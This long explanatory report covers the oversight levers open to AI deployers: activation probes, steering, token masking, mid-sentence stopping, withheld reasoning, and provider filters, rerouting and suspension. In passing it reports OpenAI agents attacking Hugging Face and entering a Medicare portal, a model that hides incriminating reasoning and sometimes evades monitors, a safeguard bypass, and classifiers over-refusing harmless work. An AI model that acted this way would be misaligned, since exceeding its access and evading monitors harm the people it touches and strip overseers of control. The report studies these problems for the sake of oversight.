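Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores the whole of every exchange while Claude is writing. If the score is above a threshold, a separate classifier also evaluates the exchange, and the final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The design resembles auto mode's two stages, but its first stage adds almost no computation because it uses a probe.

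Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, running it alongside the existing safeguards without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges, which it would have stopped in live use. The system used 3.5% as much computing power as Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers.

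These figures show that the system uses little compute and rarely interrupts people, but not how many of the 500 were harmful or how many harmful exchanges went through. In offline tests, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, so it would probably be a poor filter on its own.

Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer and technology company, is a closer comparison for the shop. In 2025 it began using probes to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it could remove them before further processing. The probes run on a small self-hosted model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message in parallel with the main model. This design works even if the main model is an external service, but it can only classify the text and can't measure what the main model computes.

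Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, developed the probes with Rakuten and describes the tests in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, so this is a vendor's account of its own work. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes only on invented personal data, then tested them on real messages. Probes that used a sparse autoencoder handled this change better than probes on the raw activations. The best probe had an F1 score of 96, compared with 51 for the small model it ran on when the developers asked that model to find the data. Larger language models used as judges did about as well as the probe but cost 10 to 500 times as much.

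However, an even smaller text classifier that the developers had trained for the task found as many complete items as the probe and more partial ones. Goodfire acknowledges that such a classifier is sometimes the better choice. But once the small model is running, Rakuten can add a probe for another kind of data with almost no extra computation.

### How much do activations add?

A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure so, as Gao points out, they can't contain any information that isn't already in the complete text and the weights. An ideal classifier with access to both would gain nothing from a probe on the activations. Real classifiers aren't ideal, so a probe can still extract the information more easily or with less compute.

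*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors that used a model's activations from the original exchange with monitors that used activations the same model computed from an altered copy of it, such as a paraphrase. The monitors predicted whether the model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an injected instruction. Those using the original activations were consistently better, but by at most 0.014 in AUROC over the best alternative. The benefit was larger in cases where paraphrasing the input would have changed the model's behaviour.

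They also found that activations recomputed from the exact text worked almost as well as the live ones. Saving every activation would take a lot of storage, so the shop can save the text and the weights instead. If it trains a new probe in December to detect wrongly offered vouchers, it can run the probe on all the conversations since January.

### Steering and its side effects

Instead of only measuring activations, the deployer can change them:

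h′ = h + αv

This is called steering, where v is a direction associated with some behaviour and α sets the strength. To make replies friendlier, the shop could run friendly and curt replies through the model and subtract the average activations of the curt ones from those of the friendly ones. It would then add a multiple of the difference to the model's activations as the model writes. The weights and the prompt stay the same, and the shop can turn steering off at any token.

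Steering one behaviour can affect others, and it can also affect probes. If a probe uses the steered activations, its score changes by α(w·v). Suppose the direction for friendliness is v = (−1, 0, 0.5). With the weights of the shop's threat probe, w·v is −0.3. At a strength of α = 4, the score of the threatening message falls from 1.1 to −0.1, which is below the threshold, so the probe no longer triggers even though the message is just as threatening. A deployer that adds steering should therefore test its probes again.

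Side effects on the model's own behaviour are harder to calculate. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three language models. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of the effect that one behaviour had on another. The paper proposes a different method that forecasts many of the side effects before deployment.

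Steering can also damage general abilities. On Llama-3.3-70B, one method for making answers more honest lowered the model's accuracy on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, by 16 points. According to *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), neutral text fell on the wrong side of the method's boundary for honesty, so the method steered harmless text as well. Using the same method to make the model more compassionate left its abilities mostly intact.

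Steering doesn't always damage a model's performance. *Angular Steering* (2025) tested a method that rotates activations instead of adding to them, and most models kept their benchmark scores at every angle, though one small model did worse at about a third of the angles. But *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that stronger steering generally causes more side effects, and that no steering method had a clearly better balance of effect and side effects than asking for the behaviour in the prompt.

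Steering is also an unreliable way to correct errors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering against false statements failed in all seven models tested, although probes could detect some of the errors in advance. If a probe indicates that the shop's agent is about to make a mistake, holding the action for a person to review is safer than steering the model. To change the tone of replies, the shop should try a better prompt before steering.

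### Ruling out tokens

Before the serving software picks a token, it converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. In constrained decoding, the software first sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity. Since e to the power of minus infinity is zero, the model can't produce those tokens.

Suppose the agent is writing the tool call for the refund and has reached "amount: 40". The correct next step is to end the number, but another zero has a slightly higher score:

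| Next token | Score | Probability | Probability with "0" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 54% | 0% |
| End of number | 1.8 | 36% | 79% |
| Decimal point | 0.5 | 10% | 21% |

Without the mask, the agent is more likely than not to write at least 400. With it, the agent either ends the number at 40 or adds a decimal point, after which the mask allows only zeros. The model in this example uses one token per digit, but many models have single tokens for multi-digit numbers, so the software has to work out which tokens could still lead to a permitted amount.

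OpenAI's strict mode, described earlier, offers something similar in an external service, but the shop can only specify a format that OpenAI supports. On its own server, the shop can look up the price of each order and change the mask at each token.

Like strict mode, a mask can't guarantee that a permitted value is the right one. If the shop allows only order numbers from its database, the agent can't invent one, but if the customer's order isn't there, the agent has to choose somebody else's. The shop should always allow an option such as "not found". A mask on words is also easy to get around by accident, because an agent that can't write "refund" in a reply can still promise to "return your money". Since the amount passes through the shop's own code, the one-line rule at the action gate catches the same error without access to the model. The mask is useful mainly because it avoids a refused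 call and a retry.

### Stopping in mid-sentence

The serving software can stop the model after any token, which at 80 tokens a second means every 12.5 milliseconds. It can stop a tool call before the closing bracket, leaving an incomplete call that the application can't run. It can also stop the model during the reasoning text, before the answer begins, although reasoning text isn't always a reliable account of how a model reaches its answer.

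A probe can provide the signal to stop because it scores each token as the model writes. Stopping at any single high score would create hundreds of chances for a false alarm in a long answer, so Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic smooth the scores. They average them over 16 tokens during training. In operation, they use a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which needs less memory.

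Smoothing delays the stop a little. If harmless tokens score −2 and harmful ones 3, a plain 16-token average becomes positive at the seventh harmful token, less than a tenth of a second after the first. Microsoft's parallel filter can let through about 1,000 characters before its warning arrives. If even seven tokens are too many, the server can hold back the most recent ones until their scores are available.

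### Freezing, replaying and rolling back

The weights of a self-hosted model are files, so an organisation can save a copy of them and the serving software, and roll back to that copy at any time without anyone's permission.

With frozen weights, an organisation can rerun a past case, but the result may differ. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many requests the server processes together. If two tokens have almost the same score, the rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

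Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested three open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, set to always pick the highest-scoring token. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the number of requests in a batch led to different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. Using 32-bit numbers eliminated the differences but needs twice as much memory. Some serving programs now offer calculations that don't depend on batch size.

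If the shop reruns the 400-euro case and gets 40 euros, it can't conclude that the fault is gone. It would have to rerun the case many times to estimate how often the error occurs. Rescoring the recorded text with a probe is more dependable. In Khatri's tests, only 0.076% of probe verdicts changed when the text was identical, compared with 12.9% when the runs produced different text.

The shop can also change one thing at a time, such as removing a sentence from the returns policy, and measure whether the error becomes rarer. A customer using a copy hosted by a provider can do this too, but can be less certain that nothing else has changed in the meantime.

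### What the deployer has to supply

Besides privacy and control, self-hosting lets an organisation work without a reliable internet connection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list this among the benefits of open weights, along with the chance for outsiders to check a developer's claims. They also warn that when a developer releases the weights, the ability to oversee the model and limit harm passes to those who use it. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models.

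A service provider can watch for misuse and correct a fault for all its customers at once. A self-hosting deployer gets neither benefit automatically. It has to choose or train its own filters, set their thresholds, keep them running and decide who answers the alarms. A developer's fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who install it, so a frozen version also keeps its flaws. Tse and colleagues add that training a model further on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safeguards, so the shop should repeat the safety tests if it adapts a model to its own support conversations.

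The best open-weight models are also somewhat less capable than the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that they were about four months behind. That gap hardly matters for simple refunds, but on harder tasks a weaker model may make more errors, which leaves more for the checkpoints to catch. A deployer that upgrades often to stay close to the frontier also has more work, because each new model needs its own probe weights, steering directions and thresholds.

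An organisation that hosts its own model also has to secure it, and many seem to neglect this. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) studies servers that run Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting models that doesn't require a password by default. It cites a count of nearly 20,000 Ollama servers exposed to the public internet, and another study that found 152,137 addresses over 362 days. Some of these servers may be public on purpose.

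To find out who looks for such servers, Elzer and colleagues set up four decoys that imitated Ollama. In the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses. Most came from automated programs that searched for servers and listed their models, and a few very active addresses accounted for much of the total. Some interactions were attempts to change the installed models, run other software or use up the server's resources. The study shows how much interest exposed servers attract, but it can't show how often real ones are harmed because the decoys didn't run a model.

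An exposed server also undermines oversight. A request sent straight to the model server bypasses the deployer's gateway, which then can't filter or log it. If strangers can replace the model, the deployer no longer knows which version it is running. The deployer can avoid most of this by accepting connections only from its own gateway and requiring a password, but somebody has to set this up and keep the software up to date.

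### Access without timely detection

AI laboratories have all the access described here and specialists who know how to use it, but they can still take a long time to notice what their models have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on 11–13 July 2026. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An OpenAI agent also gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later.

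OpenAI could have stopped either agent at any token, but only if a person or program had recognised the problem in time. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack nine days after it started. If the shop's agent also goes unnoticed for nine days while making ten oversized refunds a day, the shop overpays by 32,400 euros, even if every activation is available on its own server.

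## What can the customer of an external service not see or stop?

A shop that uses an external model service knows what each buyer paid and would recognise a wrong refund at once, but it sees little of how the model produced its output. It gets no activations, seldom any token probabilities, and at most a summary of the reasoning text. The service provider may also add instructions that the shop can't read, or run tools on its own servers, where the shop may not be able to stop a tool call before it runs.

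### Activations and token probabilities

Commercial APIs for closed models return text and tool calls but no activations, so the customer can't run a probe on the model or steer it. In theory, the customer could recompute the activations from the weights and the complete text, but it doesn't have the weights, and if the provider withholds the reasoning, it doesn't have the complete text either. It could run a probe on a small model of its own, as Rakuten does, but that model would process only the visible messages.

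The customer loses less if the external service runs an open-weight model. The shop can then download the same weights, rent a machine for a day and compute activations for last month's conversations. Providers also run probes themselves, as Google and Anthropic do to detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. Customers benefit from these probes but can't use them to detect wrongly offered vouchers.

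Token probabilities would let the shop see how close the model came to writing something else. In the earlier example, after writing "amount: 40", the model gave another zero a probability of 54%. APIs that report probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, or logprobs, so the shop would receive ln(0.54), about −0.62. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced this feature for Google's Gemini models, with logprobs for the chosen token and its top alternatives. The shop could then hold any refund in which a digit of the amount had a probability below, say, 95%.

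Customers have since reported losing this signal. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt found that logprobs worked for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, another user describes requests that had worked until that day and then returned an error.

Reports differ on whether OpenAI's reasoning models return token probabilities (logprobs). A reply in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* lists "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" as the expected error, though its writer still got some from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted a confidence signal for classification had to switch reasoning off to get probabilities, and got none when the request also fixed the format of the answer. According to OpenAI's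 current guide to reasoning models, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to switch reasoning off. If probabilities still depend on that setting, customers can't get them from this model.

The shop can recover part of the signal by sending the same request several times. If the model writes 400 in 54% of runs and 40 in the rest, three runs will disagree about 75% of the time, and ten runs will almost always disagree. But ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and an error that occurs in 1% of runs would appear in only about 10% of ten-run tests.

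Token probabilities are also less informative when the model reasons first. It may settle on 400 in its reasoning text and then copy that number into the tool call with a probability near 1.

Customers have also lost some controls over the output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the documentation for Claude, customers using the newest models can't change the settings that control how often a model picks less likely tokens, or write the opening words of its reply. Several of these models also reject requests that force them to call a tool. With one of those models, the shop can't use the API to make the model look up an order before answering, but its own code can look up the order and put the result in the prompt.

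### How providers withhold reasoning text

In the refund case, the reasoning text might contain the step at which 40 became 400, but no setting gives a customer of Anthropic the original text. The customer instead receives a block that contains either a summary written by a different model or, by default on the newest models, no readable text. The block also has a "signature" field, which contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.

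Google's *Gemini thinking* describes much the same arrangement, and so does OpenAI's guide:

| Service provider | Readable original | Summary | Encrypted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | On request for the newest models | In each reasoning block |
| OpenAI | No | On request, for models that support it | By default when OpenAI doesn't store the response |
| Google | No | On request, but sometimes empty | In each reasoning step |

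Suppose the agent reasons about the complaint and then asks the shop's code to look up the order. The shop sends back the order record and the unchanged encrypted block. The provider's server decrypts the block, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, explains that the block goes to the customer because in some modes the provider doesn't keep the conversation between requests, so the customer's software has to carry it. The shop's logs may therefore contain the reasoning behind every refund in a form that only the provider can read.

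These blocks can interfere with the shop's checkpoints. If a program masks a card number in a tool result that the model has already reasoned about, OpenAI discards the reasoning that follows the edited text, from GPT-6.2 onwards. Anthropic may reject the whole request on its newest models. The shop should therefore mask the number before the model first reads it, and in the same way every time.

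A customer that asks for the model's internal reasoning in the reply may get a refusal. With some models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the customer also can't turn hidden reasoning off.

While an external model reasons, the customer has little information for deciding whether to stop it. If the customer ran the model on its own server, it could let a probe interrupt the model mid-sentence. With an external service that returns no summary of the reasoning, the customer can close the connection after a set time or limit the total number of tokens, including hidden reasoning tokens. OpenAI warns that the model may reach this limit before it produces any visible answer, in which case the customer pays for an empty reply.

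Some older accounts of Claude differ from this. According to AWS's *Extended thinking* (2026), a draft from January, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full reasoning, and customers could ask their account team for access to the full reasoning of Claude 4 models. That may have been correct for those models, but Anthropic's own documentation is the better source for current ones, and Anthropic states there that customers never see the raw reasoning.

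### The reasons for withholding it

Anthropic says it withholds raw reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety, and the company's current guide describes some of its restrictions on reusing reasoning as safeguards against distillation, which means training another model on a model's output. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also mentions that leaving out raw reasoning makes responses tidier, because it is long and sometimes speculative.

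OpenAI treats its open-weight model differently. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on that model's raw reasoning, and says that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". This suggests that copying is the larger concern, because competitors have little need to copy a model they can download. If raw reasoning were dangerous in itself, OpenAI would have reason to withhold it in both cases, although the reasoning of a more capable model could contain more dangerous detail.

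Hiding the reasoning text from customers may help oversight. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it argued that reasoning text is useful for monitoring only if developers don't train it to look acceptable, and that customers shouldn't see text that hasn't had this training. If every customer could read the reasoning, providers would have a commercial motive to make it look acceptable, which could make it less informative for their own monitors.

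One objection to using an external service is that deployers can't check how the model reached its conclusion. Suppose a shop finds in its logs that the model mistakenly gave a customer a 400-euro refund. The model may have misread the price, or it may have treated the customer's anger as grounds for compensation. The shop would fix the first problem in its order lookup and the second in its returns policy. If the provider shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, such as "worked out the refund due", the shop can't tell which problem it has. It also can't measure how often summaries omit the important step, because it can't see the full reasoning.

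Customers also pay for hidden tokens, which they can't read. Sun and colleagues found that these often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one. At ten to one, a 150-token answer comes with 1,500 hidden tokens, which make up 91% of the billed output.

Sun and colleagues propose a check that keeps the model's hidden reasoning confidential. The provider turns the hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and gives an auditor a code computed from all of them, so that the provider can't alter the fingerprints later. The auditor then requests a random sample, checks it against the code and tests whether the fingerprints are related to the answer. In experiments, the method detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake. It requires the provider's cooperation, and it checks only whether the hidden text is relevant and correctly counted, so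 genuine but mistaken reasoning would pass.

### How much would the reasoning text tell the customer?

Even the original reasoning text is an imperfect record, because a model can be influenced by something it never mentions. Suppose the shop's agent refuses some refunds on suspicion of fraud, and the customer's surname influenced 10% of those refusals. Suppose the reasoning text mentions the surname in 40% of the cases it influenced and in no others. (Both figures are invented.) A reviewer who sees the surname mentioned has found a serious fault, but if it isn't mentioned, the chance that it played a part falls only from 10% to about 6%.

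Reasoning text is therefore more useful for revealing a bad reason than for ruling one out. To look for bias, the shop would do better to resend the same cases with different surnames and compare the decisions. It can do this without the reasoning text.

The record may also be getting worse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning text, and it can sometimes evade monitors. OpenAI describes the evidence as largely adversarial, meaning testers told the model to avoid the monitors. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as also reporting a decrease in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and The Stack quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease".

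In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But its reasoning text is less useful for finding the remaining cases, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that don't depend on that text. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

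Astra's design has added to the worry because its looped Transformer passes text through the same layers several times before producing a token, so the model can do more work without writing anything down. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less concerned about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody can follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard.

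If models move more of their reasoning out of the text, customers lose less when a provider withholds that text. The activations then become more important, and only the provider has them.

For now, the provider can examine what the customer can't. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools for signs of misalignment, with a system similar to the one it uses internally, which covers the reasoning text. However, nothing about a politely worded refund of 400 euros would prompt a general monitor for misaligned behaviour to flag it, and the monitor doesn't have access to the order database that would show the error.

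### The provider's own instructions

In consumer chat products, the provider's standing instructions come before anything the user writes, while API customers mostly write their own. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* describes a cryptographer's attempt to extract hidden instructions from the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, and concludes that there were none. When asked, the models still described such instructions and made up plausible wording for them. A model's account of its own instructions is therefore poor evidence of what they are.

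One person's experiments can't rule out every kind of hidden text, and providers do add some. For example, Anthropic writes the customer's reasoning settings into the prompt, which is unlikely to affect a refund. The instructions to the model that writes the summaries matter more because they determine what a reviewer can read, and AWS notes that those instructions can change.

A provider can also make the model behave differently for different users. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. This is a reasonable safeguard against cyberattacks, but two customers could send the same prompt and get different answers, and the one who gets more refusals may not be able to find out why.

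### When the provider carries out the action

If the shop runs the refund tool, its own code can hold every payment for approval, even with a closed model. Some Claude models write a short update before a tool call on what they have just found and what they will do next. The shop could show this update beside the amount on its approval screen. But the model may skip the update, and Anthropic returns only a summary of it, so approval shouldn't depend on it.

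Server tools leave the customer with less control. Suppose a shop's agent uses the provider's web search to trace a parcel and includes the shopper's name and home address in the query. The provider has already sent the query by the time the shop's code receives a record of it. The shop can only prevent this in advance, for instance by leaving web search out of conversations that contain personal data.

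In a third arrangement, another company runs the tool and the model provider calls it directly. For example, the shop's payment company might offer a refund tool, and the shop would give the model provider the credentials to use it. The call would never pass through the shop's application. OpenAI added such remote tools to its API in May 2025. By default, the API returned the proposed call to the customer and waited for approval before sending anything to the other company. Developers could turn approval off for all tools or for particular ones.

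| Who runs the refund tool | When the shop gets the proposed amount | Can the shop stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | Before the payment | Yes, in its own code |
| The payment company, with approval on | Before the payment | Yes, through the provider's approval step |
| The payment company, with approval off | Usually after the payment | No, but the payment company may refuse it |
| The provider, as part of an agent it runs | Depends on the product | Only if the product offers approval or limits |

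The approval setting gives the shop back its action gate, although the shop now relies on the provider's software to wait for the answer. The shop also has to use the pause to check each request. Developers may have a script approve every request so that the agent runs faster, which has the same effect as turning approval off. A script that compares the amount with the order record would be almost as fast and would stop the 400-euro request.

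If the provider runs the whole agent, the customer depends on the controls the product offers. Anthropic, for example, offers approval settings for each kind of action. OpenAI lets developers send instructions while a response is still running. This helps correct a long task, but an instruction such as "don't pay that refund" may arrive too late, and nothing forces the model to follow it.

### Does the case against black-box audits apply to daily work?

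Outside auditors can face a similar lack of access. With only black-box access, they can send inputs and read outputs but can't look inside the model. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous audit also needs white-box access, to things such as weights and activations, and "outside-the-box" access, to information such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

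They argue that black-box testing gives little general understanding of a model, so failures on untested inputs can go unnoticed. They say it also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately, and that its results can mislead, for example if the model saw the test questions in training. They add that explanations based only on outputs are often unreliable, and that a failed test gives developers little help in fixing the fault.

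Untested inputs are a less serious problem for the shop than for an auditor, who has to predict from a limited number of tests how a model will behave for everyone who uses it. The shop has to judge only the outputs it receives, and it can check each one. If its code compares every refund with the payment, it can stop a wrong amount without knowing why the model chose it. Such checks work only if the shop can hold the action and recognise the error from the output. They wouldn't work for a refusal on suspicion of fraud, because a well-written reply can hide a bad reason.

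Being unable to separate the parts also causes problems in daily work. If the shop's agent stops answering complaints about kitchen knives, the cause could be the model, a filter on the provider's servers or a stricter setting for users the provider has flagged. The shop can try different wordings and compare the results, but it can't switch off the provider's filter to see whether the refusals stop.

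The shop can partly avoid misleading results by testing on its own past complaints, which the model is unlikely to have seen in training. The results still apply only to the version it tested, and the provider may replace that version. The criticism of explanations applies fully, because a summary by another model is one step further from the computation that produced the refund.

The shop can often fix a fault without understanding it, by rewriting the prompt, adding a rule or removing a tool. It can't repair the model itself. It could try if the model were open-weight, but few shops employ anyone who knows how.

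None of this requires every customer to have the weights. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deep access without letting them copy the model, such as working on the developer's premises or through a restricted interface. An auditor with such access could compare a sample of summaries with the original reasoning and publish how often the summaries omit something important. Customers, who can't measure that rate themselves, could then decide how much to trust a summary.

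## What can the service provider change without the customer?

A test or an audit applies only to the version of the model that was running at the time. The provider of an external service can replace that version, adjust the filters around it or end the shop's access without any change to the shop's code. The provider also runs its own checkpoints, which can stop a request before anything reaches the shop's gates for review.

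### When the provider's filter stops a request

Many current Claude models run behind classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the customer then receives a normal response, not an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response usually gives a category, such as cyber harm, biological harm or help with developing competing AI models. It also has a short explanation, though the one in Anthropic's example is general and doesn't identify the passage that caused the refusal. AWS says a refused request to Claude Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock returns the same reason for stopping and category.

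Because a refusal isn't an error, an application that checks only for failed requests will treat it as an answer. The shop's customer might then get an empty message. The filter can also act partway through a response, and Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output. If the shop's code pays a refund as soon as the tool call arrives, it may send the money before the refusal arrives, so it is safer to wait until the response is complete.

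A customer's own checkpoint can cause refusals. For example, the shop might add a "reasoning" field to its refund tool so that the employee at the action gate can read why the model chose the amount. Anthropic lists such fields among the common triggers for its refusal category covering requests for the model's internal reasoning. It suggests asking for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead, which is probably more useful to the employee.

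Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output only in categories where it has measured few false positives. It charges for refusals over biology, competing AI models and internal reasoning, but not for those over cybersecurity and general harms. The pricing therefore gives a rough idea of where Anthropic expects its filters to make mistakes.

OpenAI's extra checks on biology and cybersecurity requests can delay a response, which may look like a slow server. The response continues if it passes. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice of such a check doesn't by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. If OpenAI suspects a particular user, it may hold back the whole stream until the check is complete, as *Safety checks* describes. If the response fails the check, no text appears.

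### When a different model answers

Anthropic's customers can have the API retry a refused request on another Claude model. By default, Anthropic chooses the replacement according to the refusal category. It doesn't publish these choices for each model, and it can change them. Customers can also name up to three replacements themselves. In both cases, the response identifies the model that answered.

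After a switch, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement model for about an hour. Those responses don't contain the marker that shows a switch, because no model refused the request. If the shop counts only the markers, it might record one rerouted answer in a conversation that had ten. It should instead log which model produced each response.

If the shop tested its refund prompts on one model and another takes over halfway through a complaint, the error rate it measured may no longer apply. The shop can test a replacement it has named itself, but under the default setting it may not find out which model to test until a refusal occurs. If the replacement is overloaded, the customer still gets the original refusal.

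### Warnings, human review and suspension

Providers also look for misuse across many requests. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

The shop can limit the damage by attaching a safety identifier to each request, a stable code for the end user that doesn't reveal who they are. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, one customer's suspicious requests could otherwise temporarily cut off the whole shop. With identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after warnings and human review. But OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier it has blocked over a clear policy violation, so a mistaken block could be permanent for that user.

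Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* (2025) describes a similar process for the OpenAI models the company hosts. Microsoft emails the customer after confirming abuse and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension.

OpenAI can also stop an agent's conversation if its monitors detect signs that the agent is doing something unintended. These monitors run alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before they react. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, stopping the request doesn't undo earlier actions, and the API has no general way to resume the conversation. The shop then has to look for half-finished refunds, as it would if it had shut off the agent itself.

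Customers can subscribe to alerts from these monitors. Each alert has one of four types: possibly unintended data transfer, data access, destructive activity or "other". It also includes a reason, but OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* describes this as a customer-safe description derived from the type, so it probably adds little information beyond the type itself.

| What the provider does | What it tells the customer | What the customer may still not know |
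|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filter refuses a request | A refusal code, usually with a category | Which passage caused it |
| Anthropic reroutes a request | The name of the model that answered | Which model will answer next month |
| OpenAI restricts access over cybersecurity | An error code | Which request passed the threshold |
| OpenAI stops an agent | An error, plus an alert if the customer subscribes | Which actions to reverse |
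| Microsoft finds abuse on its platform | An email, usually with a chance to respond | How close it is to suspension |

Appeals don't necessarily fill these gaps. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes receiving a warning while building ordinary business software. The reply to the appeal identified neither the prompt nor the part of the policy at issue. This is one person's account. Providers have some reason to be vague, since a precise answer would also help people get around the filter, but without these details a customer has to guess what to change.

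### What remains to review under zero data retention

A hospital or law firm may not want a provider to keep its text or let staff read it. Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and outputs once it has processed a request. OpenAI offers this to eligible API customers. Microsoft has offered a similar arrangement to customers who don't want Microsoft to store their text for human review, or don't have the right to allow it.

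The drawback is that the provider can't go back to the text later. Some misuse and some faults, such as an agent offering vouchers to people who are owed money, become visible only across many requests. OpenAI partly makes up for this by blocking individual suspicious requests from zero-retention customers, in addition to the thresholds it applies to everyone. The customer also learns less, because the reason in a safety alert is blank for these requests. If the shop disputes a block, its own log may be the only record of what it sent.

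Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review and report them, according to its *Our commitment to Zero Data Retention*. OpenAI's *Your data* adds that the company may, with advance written notice, make a model ineligible for zero retention for particular customers. It then stores their content in encrypted logs, which its staff don't review unless the law requires it. Longform.social, an unofficial source, reports that Anthropic keeps data from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and offers no zero-retention option for them. A shop that has promised its customers zero retention would have to break that promise or stop using such a model.

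OpenAI is trying to reduce this conflict with Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns of harmful behaviour without giving staff access to the text. OpenAI planned to start introducing it in September 2026. Customers who combine it with zero retention must set up storage that they control.

### One correction for every customer

A provider with many customers can find faults that none of them would notice alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model misreads an unusual date format in one of every 20,000 requests and rejects a valid refund claim as a result. With 1,000 refunds a day, the shop would see this error about once every 20 days and would probably treat each case as an isolated mistake. A provider handling ten million similar requests a day would have 500 examples daily and could then correct the fault for every customer at once.

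This works only for faults that show in the text, so it wouldn't help with the 400-euro refund unless the prompt contained the price.

Anthropic made such a correction to Claude Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way past the model's safeguards in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within weeks the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Customers didn't have to install anything.

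However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that harmful ones are less likely to get through, and it had already used a wider margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Because the provider controls the classifier centrally, the side effects of a correction spread as quickly as the correction itself, and a software company that had measured its refusal rate before the change would have needed to measure it again afterwards.

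### Names that stay the same while the model changes

Anthropic announced that change, but providers don't have to announce everything. A silent update is an undisclosed change to a served model or its surrounding software that alters behaviour. The weights may stay the same. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the classifiers that decline requests, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A provider could create a similar difference overnight by changing a filter, the model's standing instructions or the rules that route requests.

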